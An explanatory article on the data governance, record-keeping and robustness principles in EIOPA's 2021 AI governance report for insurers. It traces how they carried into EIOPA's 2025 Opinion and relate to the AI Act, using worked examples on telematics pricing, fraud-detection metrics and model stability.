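# Data governance, record keeping, robustness and performance in the 2021 AI principles of EIOPA's digital ethics group

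## What did EIOPA's expert group publish in 2021, and what status do its principles have?

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the European Union agency that gives national authorities common guidance to help them supervise insurers and pension funds consistently. On 17 June 2021 it published *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles*, which sets out six principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in insurance. Outside stakeholders on EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in Insurance wrote the document. Two of the principles deal with the data and records behind an AI system and with the system's reliability in use. The principles are not binding, although later texts with more legal weight cover many of the same subjects.

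### Why EIOPA convened the group

The group grew out of a review of data analytics in motor and health insurance that EIOPA began in the summer of 2018. The review surveyed 222 insurers and intermediaries from 28 jurisdictions. The participating insurers accounted for about 60% of motor and health premiums in their national markets. EIOPA's *Big Data Analytics in Motor and Health Insurance* (2019) reported that 31% of firms already used AI or machine learning, mainly for pricing, underwriting and claims, and that another 24% were at the proof-of-concept stage.

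According to the findings, firms quite often bought data from outside vendors, along with algorithms for scoring a customer's credit, driving or claims. Their models often captured correlations without showing causes, and a model trained on biased historical data would reinforce the bias unless the firm governed it properly. EIOPA thought that most firms had sound data governance or were building it, but still wanted more work on fairness, accuracy, transparency, auditability and explainability.

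EIOPA set up the expert group in September 2019 to examine AI in insurance from an ethical perspective. Of the 40 members listed in the report, roughly a third worked for insurance companies, including AXA, Aviva and Zurich. Others came from universities, consultancies, the actuarial profession and consumer bodies such as BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The original brief was to write principles of "digital responsibility". The group narrowed this to AI, partly to align with the European Commission, whose own expert group had issued *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The insurance group adapted the seven requirements in those guidelines to its sector. "Privacy and data governance" became data governance and record keeping, and "technical robustness and safety" became robustness and performance.

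The group's membership was so mixed that the text was bound to be a compromise. According to its disclaimer, the members support the overall framework but "do not necessarily agree with every single statement", and their views are not necessarily EIOPA's. On the day of publication, EIOPA (2021) welcomed the findings as a starting point, described the guidance as "non-binding and illustrative", and promised to use it when looking for possible supervisory initiatives.

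### The six principles, and the two covered here

The six principles are proportionality; fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; human oversight; data governance and record keeping; and robustness and performance. The group addressed them to "insurance firms", a term that covers insurers and the intermediaries that sell insurance.

Under the principle of data governance and record keeping, a firm should base its data governance on data protection law throughout the life of an AI system. The data should be accurate, complete, appropriate and securely stored, and the firm should hold external data to the same standards as its own. It should also keep appropriate records of how it managed the data and built the model, particularly for high-impact use cases, so that others can trace and audit the results.

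Under the principle of robustness and performance, firms should use robust AI systems, whether built in-house or bought, taking into account the intended use and the potential for harm. A system should be fit for purpose, and the firm should monitor its performance continuously with relevant metrics. Calibration (adjusting a model's outputs to match observed results), validation (checking that the model does what its designers intended) and reproducibility (being able to rebuild the model and get the same results) should be sound enough to keep outcomes stable over time. The firm should run the system on resilient IT infrastructure and secure it against cyber-attacks.

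Neither principle contains a number. They rely mostly on words such as "appropriate", "robust" and "sound", whose meaning depends partly on the guidance in the report's later chapters and partly on older law.

The two most relevant bodies of law are Solvency II and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Solvency II, made up of Directive 2009/138/EC and Delegated Regulation 2015/35, is the EU's set of rules on insurers' capital, governance and reporting. It requires an insurer to run an effective system of governance and to set aside technical provisions, the amount it needs to meet its obligations to policyholders. An insurer may calculate its required capital with its own internal model if the supervisor approves the model. The GDPR, Regulation 2016/679, governs the use of information about identifiable people and gives extra protection to special categories such as health data.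 Insurers therefore already had rules for data and models when the expert group wrote its AI principles. The group presented the principles of data governance and record keeping, and of robustness and performance, as extensions of the controls that insurers already place on their critical models.

### How a firm decides how strict its controls must be

Proportionality is the first of the six principles because it determines how strictly a firm applies the other five. The group asks firms to rate the impact of each AI use case, meaning one application of AI to one task, such as motor pricing or fraud detection. The firm then chooses governance measures to match that impact and judges whether the measures together are enough.

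Impact here means potential harm to consumers or to the firm. The firm rates the severity and the likelihood of the harm, each as high, medium or low, and combines the two ratings in a grid. The combined rating is high if both ratings are high, or if one is high and the other medium. It is medium if both are medium, or if one is high and the other low. Every other combination is low.

The two ratings are based on 17 indicators. Six concern severity for consumers, including how many people the system affects, whether they are vulnerable and whether the line of business is essential to them. Four concern severity for the firm: business continuity, finances, legal position and reputation. The other seven concern likelihood. They are traits, such as complexity, novelty, automated decisions and reliance on outside suppliers, that make failure more likely where governance is poor, so a firm can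 apply them before it has any record of failures. Much of the scheme comes from two assessments that firms already knew, the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR for harm to consumers and the own risk and solvency assessment under Solvency II for harm to the firm.

Take two systems at the same motor insurer. One is a machine-learning model that sets premiums. The other is a software robot in the back office that copies figures from garage invoices into the accounts. The criteria in the report's second annex give roughly these ratings:

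| Indicator | Motor pricing model | Invoice robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consumers affected | High: every applicant and renewing customer | Low: no direct effect |
| Consumer interests | High: it sets what people pay | Low: back-office work |
| Line of business | High: motor cover is compulsory | High, on a literal reading |
| Business continuity | High: the firm cannot issue policies without it | Medium: staff can type in the figures for a while |
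| Evaluation or scoring | High: it scores risk | Low: none |
| Automated decisions | High if it quotes alone, medium if it advises an underwriter | Low: it decides nothing |
| Novelty | Medium: new rules in an existing process | Low: an existing process, automated |
| Type of data | Medium: ordinary personal data | Medium: invoices may name customers |

Severity is clearly high for the pricing model, so its rating on the grid is high whether likelihood is medium or high. The robot's rating is low on any sensible reading. The expert group gives simple back-office automation as its example of a low-impact case, for which the necessary measures "would be very limited".

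The robot is rated "high" on only one indicator, so its overall rating depends on the firm's judgement. The group expressly allows a firm to treat a system as high-impact if any single indicator is high, which would make the robot high-impact. A firm may also weigh the indicators against each other, give more weight to vulnerable consumers than to its own reputation, or use more than three levels. The group asks only that the firm set the weights responsibly.

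Two firms can therefore rate the same system differently. Suppose both buy the same tool for scoring claims for fraud, and claims handlers see the score before they decide. The first firm notes that the tool flags few claims and that a person makes every decision, so it rates severity, likelihood and the use case as medium. The second gives most weight to the harm a false accusation does to a vulnerable claimant, so it rates severity as high and classes the use case as high-impact. The report's most demanding record-keeping advice covers only high-impact applications, so it applies only to the second firm.

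Some of this variation is reasonable, because a tool that handles nearly all of one insurer's claims and a small fraction of another's is more dangerous to the first. But an outsider cannot tell from the scheme whether firms' assessments differ because of their circumstances or their preferences. The criteria use the terms "high number" and "reduced number" of consumers without giving figures, and the annex describes high and low model complexity but leaves the medium level blank. The group does ask each firm to name the people responsible for the assessment, document it and keep the record. An auditor can therefore see which weights a firm chose, but has no standard for judging them wrong.

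Laws such as Solvency II and the GDPR apply to low-impact systems just as they do to any others, so the impact assessment affects only the measures that the report adds to these legal requirements.

### What has changed since 2021

The report is still non-binding, but EIOPA has since taken up much of it in its own *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, dated 6 August 2025. The Opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how they should interpret existing insurance law where insurers and intermediaries use AI. EIOPA maintains that the Opinion creates no new requirements, which is open to dispute. In practice, firms will encounter it through their supervisors' expectations, which gives it more force for most firms than the 2021 report had.

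Under the Opinion, firms also start with an impact assessment, with similar criteria and again no fixed weights. Its annex reproduces the expert group's indicators and list of records, with a warning that they are illustrations, not prescriptive guidance. However, the Opinion covers a narrower range of models. In 2021 the group used the definition of AI in the Commission's draft law of that year, which included statistical approaches in general, and added that its advice was relevant to other data analytics too. EIOPA now uses the definition in the final law and cites Commission guidelines that exclude some uses of long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression. A traditional motor tariff may therefore be AI under the 2021 report but not under the 2025 Opinion. EIOPA reminds supervisors that insurance law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models whether or not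 they count as AI.

That final law is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some AI practices and imposes detailed duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not list any insurance use as high-risk, so the expert group was writing for a sector to which those duties seemed unlikely to apply. The adopted Act lists one insurance use as high-risk: risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. EIOPA's Opinion covers the AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including those used in motor and home insurance, claims handling and fraud detection.

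"High-risk" in the Act therefore means something different from "high-impact" in the 2021 report. The motor pricing model in the table is a high-impact use case but not a high-risk system. A life insurer's pricing model is high-risk because the legislature listed that use, regardless of the weights the insurer prefers. The Act has a narrow exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

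The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to insurers. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for life and health insurance pricing to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change the list of high-risk uses. It also confirmed that a system already in service before the new date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that starts using a life pricing model earlier in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt for years. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

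EIOPA left life and health pricing out of its Opinion to avoid an overlap with the AI Act, but because of the postponement, the Act's detailed duties will not apply to that pricing until December 2027. Until then, neither those duties nor EIOPA's AI-specific guidance covers the insurance uses that the legislature considered most sensitive. Solvency II and the GDPR still apply to them, and insurers looking for AI guidance written for their sector can still use the 2021 report, which covers every line of private insurance.

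EIOPA plans to review national supervisors' practices in this area two years after the Opinion's publication, to judge how far they have converged. The review will start in August 2027, about four months before the high-risk duties begin.

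## What does the report ask of training data and of the records kept about a model?

A machine-learning model takes its structure from its training data, so errors in the data reappear in the results. In the data chapter of its 2021 report, EIOPA's expert group set out tests for the data and listed records that would let an outsider check the model. For example, a motor insurer might price policies using telematics, which is data on how people drive. Its customers install an app that records speed, braking and time of travel, and a model uses these recordings to calculate a premium.

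### Three tests of data quality

The group took its three tests, accuracy, completeness and appropriateness, from Solvency II's rules on internal models and gave each one three parts.

To count as accurate, data must contain no material errors, and the firm must use it consistently and record it promptly and in the same way over time. The telematics insurer would fail the last requirement if an app update changed the threshold for "harsh braking" and nobody adjusted the older figures.

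Data is complete if it includes enough history and all relevant parameters, and the firm has not left out relevant data without justification. Two summers of trip data would probably be too little history for a model that also prices winter driving.

Data is appropriate if it suits its purpose and the assumptions behind the modelling technique, and if estimates made from it contain no material errors. Because this depends on the model as well as the data, the group wants firms to reassess the data for every new model.

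None of the nine parts has a threshold, so a firm has to decide what "material" and "sufficient" mean. The scope is also unclear. The principle applies the three tests to all AI systems, but the title of the table that lists their parts mentions only high-impact applications. Perhaps the group meant every system to pass the tests in general and high-impact systems to pass them in detail, but it did not say so. The nine parts omit bias, which the group covers in its advice on handling the data.

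### From collection to post-processing

A firm should collect data from sources that suit the task and cover a diverse population and, where possible, adverse scenarios. The group draws attention to people who leave little digital data. For the telematics insurer, these include drivers who have no smartphone or refuse tracking. A model trained on too narrow a set of people may predict their claims well but misprice everyone else, a failure known as overfitting. In its chapter on fairness, the group adds that privacy rights "should not come with a high price".

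The firm first checks the format and quality of the data, then removes duplicates and invalid entries and fills in missing values. It should also remove protected attributes such as gender and ethnicity, along with any proxies for them that it cannot justify. A proxy is an apparently neutral variable that closely tracks a protected attribute. Many useful rating factors track protected attributes to some degree, so which ones a firm should remove depends largely on what counts as a justification. EIOPA's 2025 Opinion repeats two examples from Commission guidance. A motor insurer may price on engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not on the driver's height or weight.

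Modellers also build new variables, or features, from the raw data, such as harsh braking events per 100 kilometres. They choose thresholds and exclusions for each feature. The group asks firms to make these transformations traceable where they significantly affect the data or the model.

After training, at the stage the group calls post-processing, the firm should check the outputs for signs of poor data and try to reduce discriminatory bias in the trained model. Telematics, wearables, social media, images and credit scores need the closest attention, because they are new and because behaviour can correlate strongly with protected traits. The group considers a loop of verification and correction essential for such data. Intermediaries can help because they talk to customers. A broker might learn, for instance, that a telematics app has been logging trips a customer took as a passenger.

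These checks also apply to bought data. Within the firm, only the appropriate business users should have access to the data, with stricter limits for health data than for anonymised website data. For pricing, the group also wants guidelines on who may use or edit highly sensitive data.

### The eleven records

The group says that keeping records allows a firm to trace and verify disputed decisions and helps prevent careless misuse of a model. For high-impact use cases, it recommends a repository of all deployed models and eleven types of record, whether the firm built or bought the model.

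| Record | What the firm writes down | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for using AI | The business task and how it fits the firm's strategy | Whether the firm uses the model only for that task |
| Integration into IT | How the model fits into existing systems, and significant changes | Whether a fault could come from a connected system |
| Staff involved | Roles, responsibilities and training needs | Who was responsible for each step |
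| Data collection | How the firm selected, collected and labelled data and looked for bias | Whether the model learned from sound examples |
| Data preparation | Variables and their ranges; how the firm built the data sets and features, and why | Whether each feature measures what the firm intended |
| Data post-processing | How, when and how often the firm improves the data | Whether the firm made its corrections on time |
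| Technical choices | Reasons for the algorithm, exact library references, limitations and trade-offs | Which software the firm used, and whether it considered alternatives |
| Code and data | Code, training data, hyperparameters and random seeds | Whether a second training run gives the same model |
| Model performance | Measures, satisfactory levels, and timing of reviews and retraining | Whether the firm kept using a model that missed its own targets |
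| Model security | Protections against attack and manipulation | Whether those protections exist and work |
| Ethics and trustworthiness assessment | The impact assessment and the measures that address its risks | Whether the controls match the risks |

A firm should explain in its data collection record how it established the "ground truth", the real-world data from which the model learns. In fraud detection this often consists of past decisions by claims staff, and the group warns that such labels can reflect the staff's prejudices. Burning Cost, a website for insurance pricing teams, says that a firm that trains a claims cost model on the claims it paid within 12 months should also record what that choice implies, including that the model will underestimate the cost of serious injuries, which often take years to settle.

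### Why seeds and software versions matter

The code and data record should let an auditor repeat the training. Training usually involves random draws, for example to decide which customers go into the test set, so the auditor needs the seed as well as the code and data. The seed is the starting number from which a computer generates the draws, and the same seed always gives the same draws. The auditor also needs the hyperparameters, which are settings that the modeller fixes before training, such as the number of decision trees in the model.

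Libraries are packages of ready-made code, and their default settings or calculations can change between versions. Burning Cost therefore advises firms to write "LightGBM 4.3.0", not just "LightGBM" (a library for building decision-tree models). If the seed, a setting or a version number is missing, a second run may give a slightly different model and different premiums for some customers. An auditor then cannot tell whether the difference comes from an error or from chance.

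Repeating the training in this way tests reproducibility. Traceability means following one result back through the model and the data preparation to the original data. A firm can have either without the other. For example, an insurer that has kept the trained model and a customer's driving data can trace her premium even after deleting the training data. If it loses her driving data, it can't trace the premium, even if it can rebuild the model exactly. The group blurs this distinction. It mentions traceability and auditability in the principle, but asks for "reproducibility / traceability" in a heading later in the chapter, as if the two were interchangeable.

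The group also makes an exception that weakens its demand for reproducibility. Firms should record the code of any model they put into production, but need to keep training data, hyperparameters and seeds only for high-impact uses. Even then, a firm that finds this "too burdensome" may take other measures, as long as the model remains auditable and the firm accountable. The group does not define "too burdensome" or suggest alternatives. One alternative would be to save each trained model and log its inputs and outputs, which would preserve traceability but not reproducibility.

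### Reconstructing a disputed premium

Suppose the telematics insurer retrains its model every quarter. A driver's premium rises from €540 last March to €690 at her renewal this March. She complains in October, after the insurer has replaced the model two more times.

The insurer first has to find the model version that set her price, which was the one retrained in February. The model performance record should include when the model was retrained, and the repository should contain the model. The insurer also needs her driving data as it stood in March and the code that turned it into features. If it runs the February model on those features, the result should be €690. A different result would suggest that something outside the model changed the price, perhaps a discount rule in another system. The IT integration record should help the insurer find it.

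The insurer can then explain the increase if it still has last year's model. If that model gives €600 for her new driving data, her driving accounts for €60 of the increase and the newer model for €90. The split might differ if the insurer calculated the effect of the newer model before the effect of the new data.

She might reply that the €90 is a mistake. Perhaps the training data counted some night-time accidents twice and made night driving look more dangerous than it is. To find out, an auditor has to retrain the February model with the original data and the same code, library versions, hyperparameters and seed. If the rebuilt model also gives €690, the auditor can be fairly confident that it matches the original, then remove the duplicates and retrain it. If the premium then falls to €640, the duplicates probably added about €50. Further runs with other seeds would show how much of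 that is chance. An insurer that relied on the exception and kept no training data could still explain the increase, but could not test for duplicates.

The list of eleven records covers the variables and their ranges, but not the values the firm held for each customer when it set the price. It also gives no retention period. A firm could therefore keep all eleven records and still be unable to rerun this driver's quote. However, keeping more personal data for longer could conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

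### Pricing, loss prevention and claims from photographs

The group treats pricing and underwriting as high-impact, so an insurer should keep the full set of records for a telematics tariff. An insurer that adds telematics to its traditional rating data should retrain the model and reconcile the combined data, checking that no errors were introduced in the process. It should record the old and new sources both separately and together. Price optimisation also adjusts the risk-based price using, for example, an estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. Because such estimates rely on behavioural data, the insurer should retrain the model more often and update its records each time.

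Loss prevention is also high-impact when the insurer uses telematics to send warnings, score driving or coach drivers. Each exchange of data leads to new analysis and messages, so the group suggests updating the records automatically.

For claims systems that assess photographs, the group asks for the full set of records if the process is fully automated. It considers the reasons for using AI and the integration into IT particularly important. Claimants supply some of the data, and their photographs may be of poor quality or framed in a way that misleads the system. The group therefore wants the insurer to specify what it needs and the claimant to comply, "in order to ensure high data quality and unbiasedness". Clear photographs improve data quality but cannot correct bias in the past claims the insurer trained the system on.

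### What survived in the 2025 Opinion

The list of records annexed to EIOPA's 2025 Opinion has the same eleven fields as in 2021, in the same order. The website Burning Cost lists only nine, leaving out data post-processing and the ethics and trustworthiness assessment. A firm that followed the website's list would not record how it corrects data over time or how it assessed the system's impact.

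The entries on reasons, IT integration, staff, data preparation, post-processing, technical choices, performance and security differ from the 2021 versions only in minor wording. The passage on how firms may describe their security mistakenly says "marketing reference to" where the 2021 text had "make reference to". New footnotes define ground truth in the data collection entry and explain seeds in the code and data entry. The ethics entry now refers to AI systems instead of AI use cases. The exception for burdensome records remains.

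The list's status has changed more than its content. In 2021 it was titled "Record keeping requirements". In February 2025, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025) offered it as an example of records that "should be kept". Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, objected to using "should" for an example and asked for an alternative in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). In the final Opinion, these are records that "could be kept". Burning Cost's description of recording seeds as an "explicit requirement" is therefore too strong.

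The main text of the Opinion still states that firms "should" keep appropriate records of their data and modelling methods. According to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), a law firm's summary of the consultation, EIOPA holds that even "should" creates no binding obligation.

The draft called for records "to ensure" reproducibility and traceability. In its response, *EIOPA Consultation*, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), which represents national actuarial associations, pointed out that some AI systems contain random elements and may not be strictly reproducible. It asked whether firms had to achieve reproducibility or only make a reasonable effort, and it raised the environmental impact of storing large data sets. EIOPA softened "ensure" to "enable" but did not answer the question. In October 2025, a note from the association's AI working group, AAE (2025), still called for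 "reasonable expectations around reproducibility and long-term data storage".

### Can training data be free of bias?

The expert group was inconsistent about bias in EIOPA's 2021 report. It asked firms in the fairness chapter to make "reasonable efforts" to remove biases, but wrote in the data chapter that pricing data "needs to be unbiased". EIOPA adopted the stricter standard in its 2025 draft, describing training data as "accurate, complete, representative and free of bias".

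Insurance Europe called this unrealistic, because bias may become apparent only after the model has processed the data, or once the model is in use and the firm compares the model's results with the objective. For instance, the telematics insurer's trip records could all be correct, and the insurer might discover only from the premiums that the model overcharges night-shift workers. Insurance Europe proposed that firms test for biased outcomes as early as makes sense and frequently after deployment. It wanted EIOPA to delete "free of bias" or at least refer only to "unwanted bias".

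The actuaries' association, AAE, also wanted a more practical standard, arguing that some biases are unknown or unavoidable, especially in systems that insurers buy and in those trained on large amounts of internet data. It suggested that insurers show they have taken "reasonable steps" to identify and reduce bias, with tests before and after modelling. It also pointed out that the draft was inconsistent, since under another paragraph, firms had to assess and correct biases in data that was supposed to have none. Insurers often lack data on protected traits such as race, which makes it harder to detect bias against a particular group. Removing such traits from the training data, as the expert group recommended, does not solve this problem and can make it worse if the firm keeps no separate copy for testing.

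In the final Opinion, EIOPA dropped "free of bias" and returned to the expert group's "reasonable efforts to remove biases". This meets Insurance Europe's main objection and comes close to the wording the actuaries proposed. EIOPA still expects firms to monitor outcomes regularly, which should help them find bias that appears only in use. It did not adopt the term "unwanted bias", but it specifically mentions "unlawful" proxies, so firms can keep a lawful rating factor such as engine size. Firms should follow their own policies when trying to remove bias, which gives them considerable say over what counts as reasonable.

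The actuaries had also asked EIOPA to require only "reasonably" complete and accurate data. EIOPA did not add the word, but it now presents the parts of each test as examples and asks firms to document and address any limitations in the data. It also removed "representative" from its description of good data, although Insurance Europe had not objected to that word. As a result, the Opinion's section on data governance no longer mentions coverage of the population, which the expert group had stressed because some people leave little digital data. EIOPA also did not explain how a firm should look for bias against people whose protected traits it does not record.

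## How should an insurer show that an AI system performs well, stays stable and is secure?

A model with good training data and full records can still predict badly, either from the start or after a period of good performance. In the robustness chapter of EIOPA's 2021 report, the expert group asks firms to define the system's task, choose metrics that suit it and decide what level of performance is acceptable. It also asks them to then monitor the results, revalidate the model and have a fall-back ready.

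### Defining the task and choosing a metric

An insurer should define the system's task first because the right metric depends on it, and because a model built for one purpose may fail at another. If the purpose changes, the system must change too. For instance, an insurer that built an image model to sort damaged cars into repairs and write-offs should not use it to set payouts without developing it further. For some high-impact uses, an insurer may also have to accept lower performance to get a model it can explain.

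The group's main example of choosing a metric is fraud detection. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 300 claims, 150 of them correctly. The model's recall, the share of frauds it finds, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Its accuracy, the share of all claims it classifies correctly, is 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%, because the model also passes 9,650 honest claims.

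A model that flags nothing is also 98% accurate. The table compares both models with a third option, in which the insurer lowers the score needed for a flag and catches 30 more frauds.

| | Flags nothing | Flags 300 claims | Flags 600 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 0 | 150 | 180 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 0 | 150 | 420 |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | Undefined | 50% | 30% |
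| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 95.6% |

The group confusingly describes "prediction accuracy" as the number of fraudulent claims detected, which recall measures as a proportion. A firm that took the term in its usual statistical sense and maximised accuracy might conclude that the model in the first column was as good as the one in the second. The group also presents detecting more fraud, reducing false negatives (frauds missed) and reducing false positives (honest claims flagged) as three different objectives. The first two are the same, because for a given set of claims, finding one more fraud means missing one fewer. The insurer has to choose between finding more fraud and suspecting fewer honest customers.

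That choice depends on what happens after the system flags a claim. If a claims handler reviews each flag, 420 false alarms mostly take up staff time and delay payments. If the system refuses claims by itself, it wrongly turns down 420 customers, and the group stresses that the burden of proving fraud is always on the insurer.

Recall is also harder to measure than the table suggests, because the insurer doesn't know how many frauds the model missed. It could investigate a random sample of the claims the model passed. But with 50 frauds among those 9,700 claims, a sample of 500 would contain only two or three frauds on average, too few for a reliable estimate. The group does not discuss this problem.

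It does ask firms to monitor performance for vulnerable consumers separately. Suppose customers over 75 made 980 of the 9,800 honest claims but received 60 of the 150 false alarms. The model would wrongly flag about 6% of their honest claims and 1% of everyone else's. None of the overall figures would show this difference.

### Setting an acceptable level

The group sets no minimum for any metric. The greater the harm a failure could cause, the stricter the standard should be, although a firm may take human oversight into account. For pricing models, the standard also depends on how uncertain the risk is and how much data the firm has. An insurer with decades of motor claims can reasonably expect more accurate predictions than one that has just started selling cyber insurance, so a single threshold would be too lenient for the first or too strict for the second.

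In return for this freedom, a firm has to explain why it considers the performance good enough. It should identify the main sources of uncertainty where it can, and say whether the data is likely to improve. If data is scarce, the firm may need expert judgement on whether the model probably overestimates or underestimates the cost for a particular group.

The group says that a firm is more likely to tolerate weak performance in a small new line of business than in one that makes up most of its portfolio, where serious mispricing could threaten its solvency. This reasoning suits the firm's finances better than its customers, because a driver whom the model overcharges by €200 loses the same amount whether the insurer has 1,000 such policies or a million. The group also asks firms to consider the consequences for consumers, but it doesn't say which standard applies when a model is harmless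 to the firm but costly to a few customers.

In claims handling, how accurate an AI system must be depends on how the insurer uses its output. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned documents into text, is usually very accurate, but errors add up in long documents. If it reads 99.5% of words correctly and the errors are independent, about 87% of 400-word documents will contain at least one mistake, possibly in a name or address. The group accepts this if the text only supplements existing client data or a person checks it. An insurer that relies on extensive automation might need to use several models that compensate for each other's weaknesses, or automatically ask claimants to confirm doubtful details.

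The group's example for loss prevention is an insurer that advises customers to make only essential trips in bad weather. The requirements can be more relaxed if this is clearly just advice, but they must be very high if the insurer might reject a claim because the customer drove anyway.

### Monitoring performance and testing stability

Errors are inevitable, so the group wants firms to understand the nature, scale and likelihood of a system's errors, and to judge whether the risk is within the limits the firm has set. A firm may have to restrict a model to the conditions in which it works. For example, a telematics insurer might find that its model is unreliable for drivers with less than 500 kilometres of recorded trips, and use its traditional tariff for them until it has more data.

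The group calls a model stable if it reliably gives similar predictions for similar inputs and its parameters and estimates change little when the training data changes. The telematics insurer could test the first property by changing one input slightly. If one more harsh braking event per 100 kilometres raises a premium from €500 to €700, the insurer should find out why. The group expects clear explanations for different prices on seemingly similar risks. When prices change significantly from one year to the next, it asks for an estimate of the effect of each major data change where possible, and does not accept a general reference to "changes in the data".

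To test stability, the insurer could train the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and price the same 1,000 drivers with each version. The model is fairly stable if a driver's premium varies by 1% or 2%, but if it varies by 20%, a few unusual records may have too much influence. The group warns about outliers and about clustered data, such as hundreds of claims from one hailstorm. An insurer can learn less about future storms from those claims than from the same number spread over many storms.

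It also recommends three comparisons:

- Back-testing compares the model's predictions for a past period with what actually happened.
- In parallel running, the firm operates two models side by side on the same cases. It can try out a new model in this way before using its results.
- The firm can compare the output with that of independent models. If they agree, the group considers the model robust.

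For comparing outputs over time, the group suggests statistics that measure the distance between them, but names none. One common choice is the population stability index. The firm sorts the outputs into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where *e* is the share of cases in a band in the earlier period, *a* is the share now, and the firm adds up the results for all bands. Suppose that 50% of a motor insurer's customers were in the low premium band last year, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high band, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band contributes 0.022, the middle band nothing and the high band 0.041, for a total of about 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as a minor change. Yet the share of customers in the most expensive band has risen by half, so the insurer should still find out why.

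The index also depends only on how many drivers are in each band, so it would be zero if 1,000 drivers moved from the low band to the high one and another 1,000 moved the other way.

Stability tests can't replace performance monitoring, because stable outputs can be wrong. If the cost of repairs rises by 25% and the insurer keeps using a model trained on older claims, similar drivers will still get similar premiums and the index may barely move, but the premiums will be too low. Back-testing on recent claims would reveal the problem, though only slowly for serious injuries. A sudden change in output may also be a correct response to a change in risk.

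Agreement between models can mislead too. If two models are trained on data that counts some night-time accidents twice, both will probably produce premiums that are too high for people who drive at night, even if one uses decision trees and the other a neural network. The group specifies "independent" models but doesn't say how independent they must be. A model trained on claims data from another source would be a better check than a second algorithm trained on the same records.

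### Revalidating a model that changes

The group asks firms to retrain, recalibrate and revalidate their systems periodically where appropriate, particularly after significant changes in the data, the economy or the law. Each firm should set a minimum frequency for revalidation and document what counts as a significant change to the model. These criteria should be stricter for more important systems, which presumably means smaller changes would trigger a review.

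A retrained model still needs validation, because retraining can change it considerably. For high-impact systems, validation should include scenario analyses and stress tests. The group gives no examples, but the telematics insurer might calculate its results for a winter with twice the usual number of icy days, or for a sharp rise in the price of spare parts. It could then see whether the model still gives plausible premiums and how large the losses would be.

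Periodic validation is less useful for fully automated systems that update themselves constantly, because the model may change substantially soon after it passes a test. For these systems, the group suggests that firms focus on justifying the outcomes and checking the process by which the model adapts. Firms also need guardrails to keep the system from giving too much weight to short-term patterns.

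Suppose a home insurer's pricing model updates every night, and a week of storms produces many claims in one district. Without a guardrail, the model might raise premiums there by 30% within days. The insurer could limit the change to 2% a month unless an actuary approves more. To validate the process, it could replay several years of past claims in order and check whether the model overreacts to each storm and how quickly it recovers. However, if the district's flood risk really has increased, the limit will keep premiums too low for longer.

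### Attacks and fall-back plans

Insurers often code their traditional models as fixed rules in their production systems. AI systems usually need more computing power, for example from a cloud provider, so firms may have to upgrade their infrastructure. Security matters more when people supervise a system loosely, because the system can do considerable harm before anyone notices.

The group warns of ordinary cyber-attacks and of adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make the model fail. For instance, a claimant might make changes to a photograph that a person would hardly see but that lead an image model to estimate far more damage. The group calls for resilient security measures but does not describe specific defences or tests. It gives a similar level of detail in its list of records, which includes the firm's description of how it protects the model.

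High-impact systems in particular need a fall-back plan in case they fail or come under attack. The group gives the example of switching from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one. An insurer that has to turn off its fraud model could send all claims above €5,000 on policies less than a month old to a handler. For pricing, the group asks what the firm would do if it had to withdraw a model at short notice because it suspected discrimination or serious underperformance.

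A fall-back works only if the insurer maintains it. An insurer that returns to a three-year-old tariff may charge too little to cover today's repair costs. If it also used that tariff's factors to train the new model, both may discriminate in the same way. The group does not ask insurers to test their fall-back plans, although an insurer could easily measure the recall and precision of its fall-back fraud rules on past claims.

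During the 2025 consultation on EIOPA's Opinion, one consumer organisation wanted people to be part of the fall-back. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation on the Opinion*, Commain proposed that insurers that cannot explain how a model produces its output should remain able to have staff process the same data and compare the results. EIOPA's final text calls for more human oversight in such cases where necessary, but not for insurers to keep this ability. Keeping it would be more demanding, since an insurer that has automated most of its claims may no longer employ enough experienced handlers.

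### Accuracy and robustness in the 2025 Opinion

In its final Opinion, EIOPA covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in five short paragraphs and again sets no thresholds. In the February draft, EIOPA (2025) wrote that the levels a system has to reach in these three areas should match its nature, scale and complexity. In the final version, it tells firms to "define" these levels themselves, following a risk-based and proportionate approach. It also expects a system to perform consistently throughout its life, whether the firm built or bought it.

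At the request of the actuaries' association, AAE, EIOPA added monitoring of model drift, a gradual loss of performance as conditions change, and of deteriorating data. EIOPA did not provide the clearer definitions of "accuracy" and "robustness" that the association had also asked for. The annexes also omit the performance indicators that the association suggested: precision, recall and the F1-score, which combines the two. In the fraud example, the F1-score is zero for the model that flags nothing, 60% with 300 flags and 45% with 600. An insurer using the F1-score would see that the first model is useless, but the score gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match the insurer's priorities.

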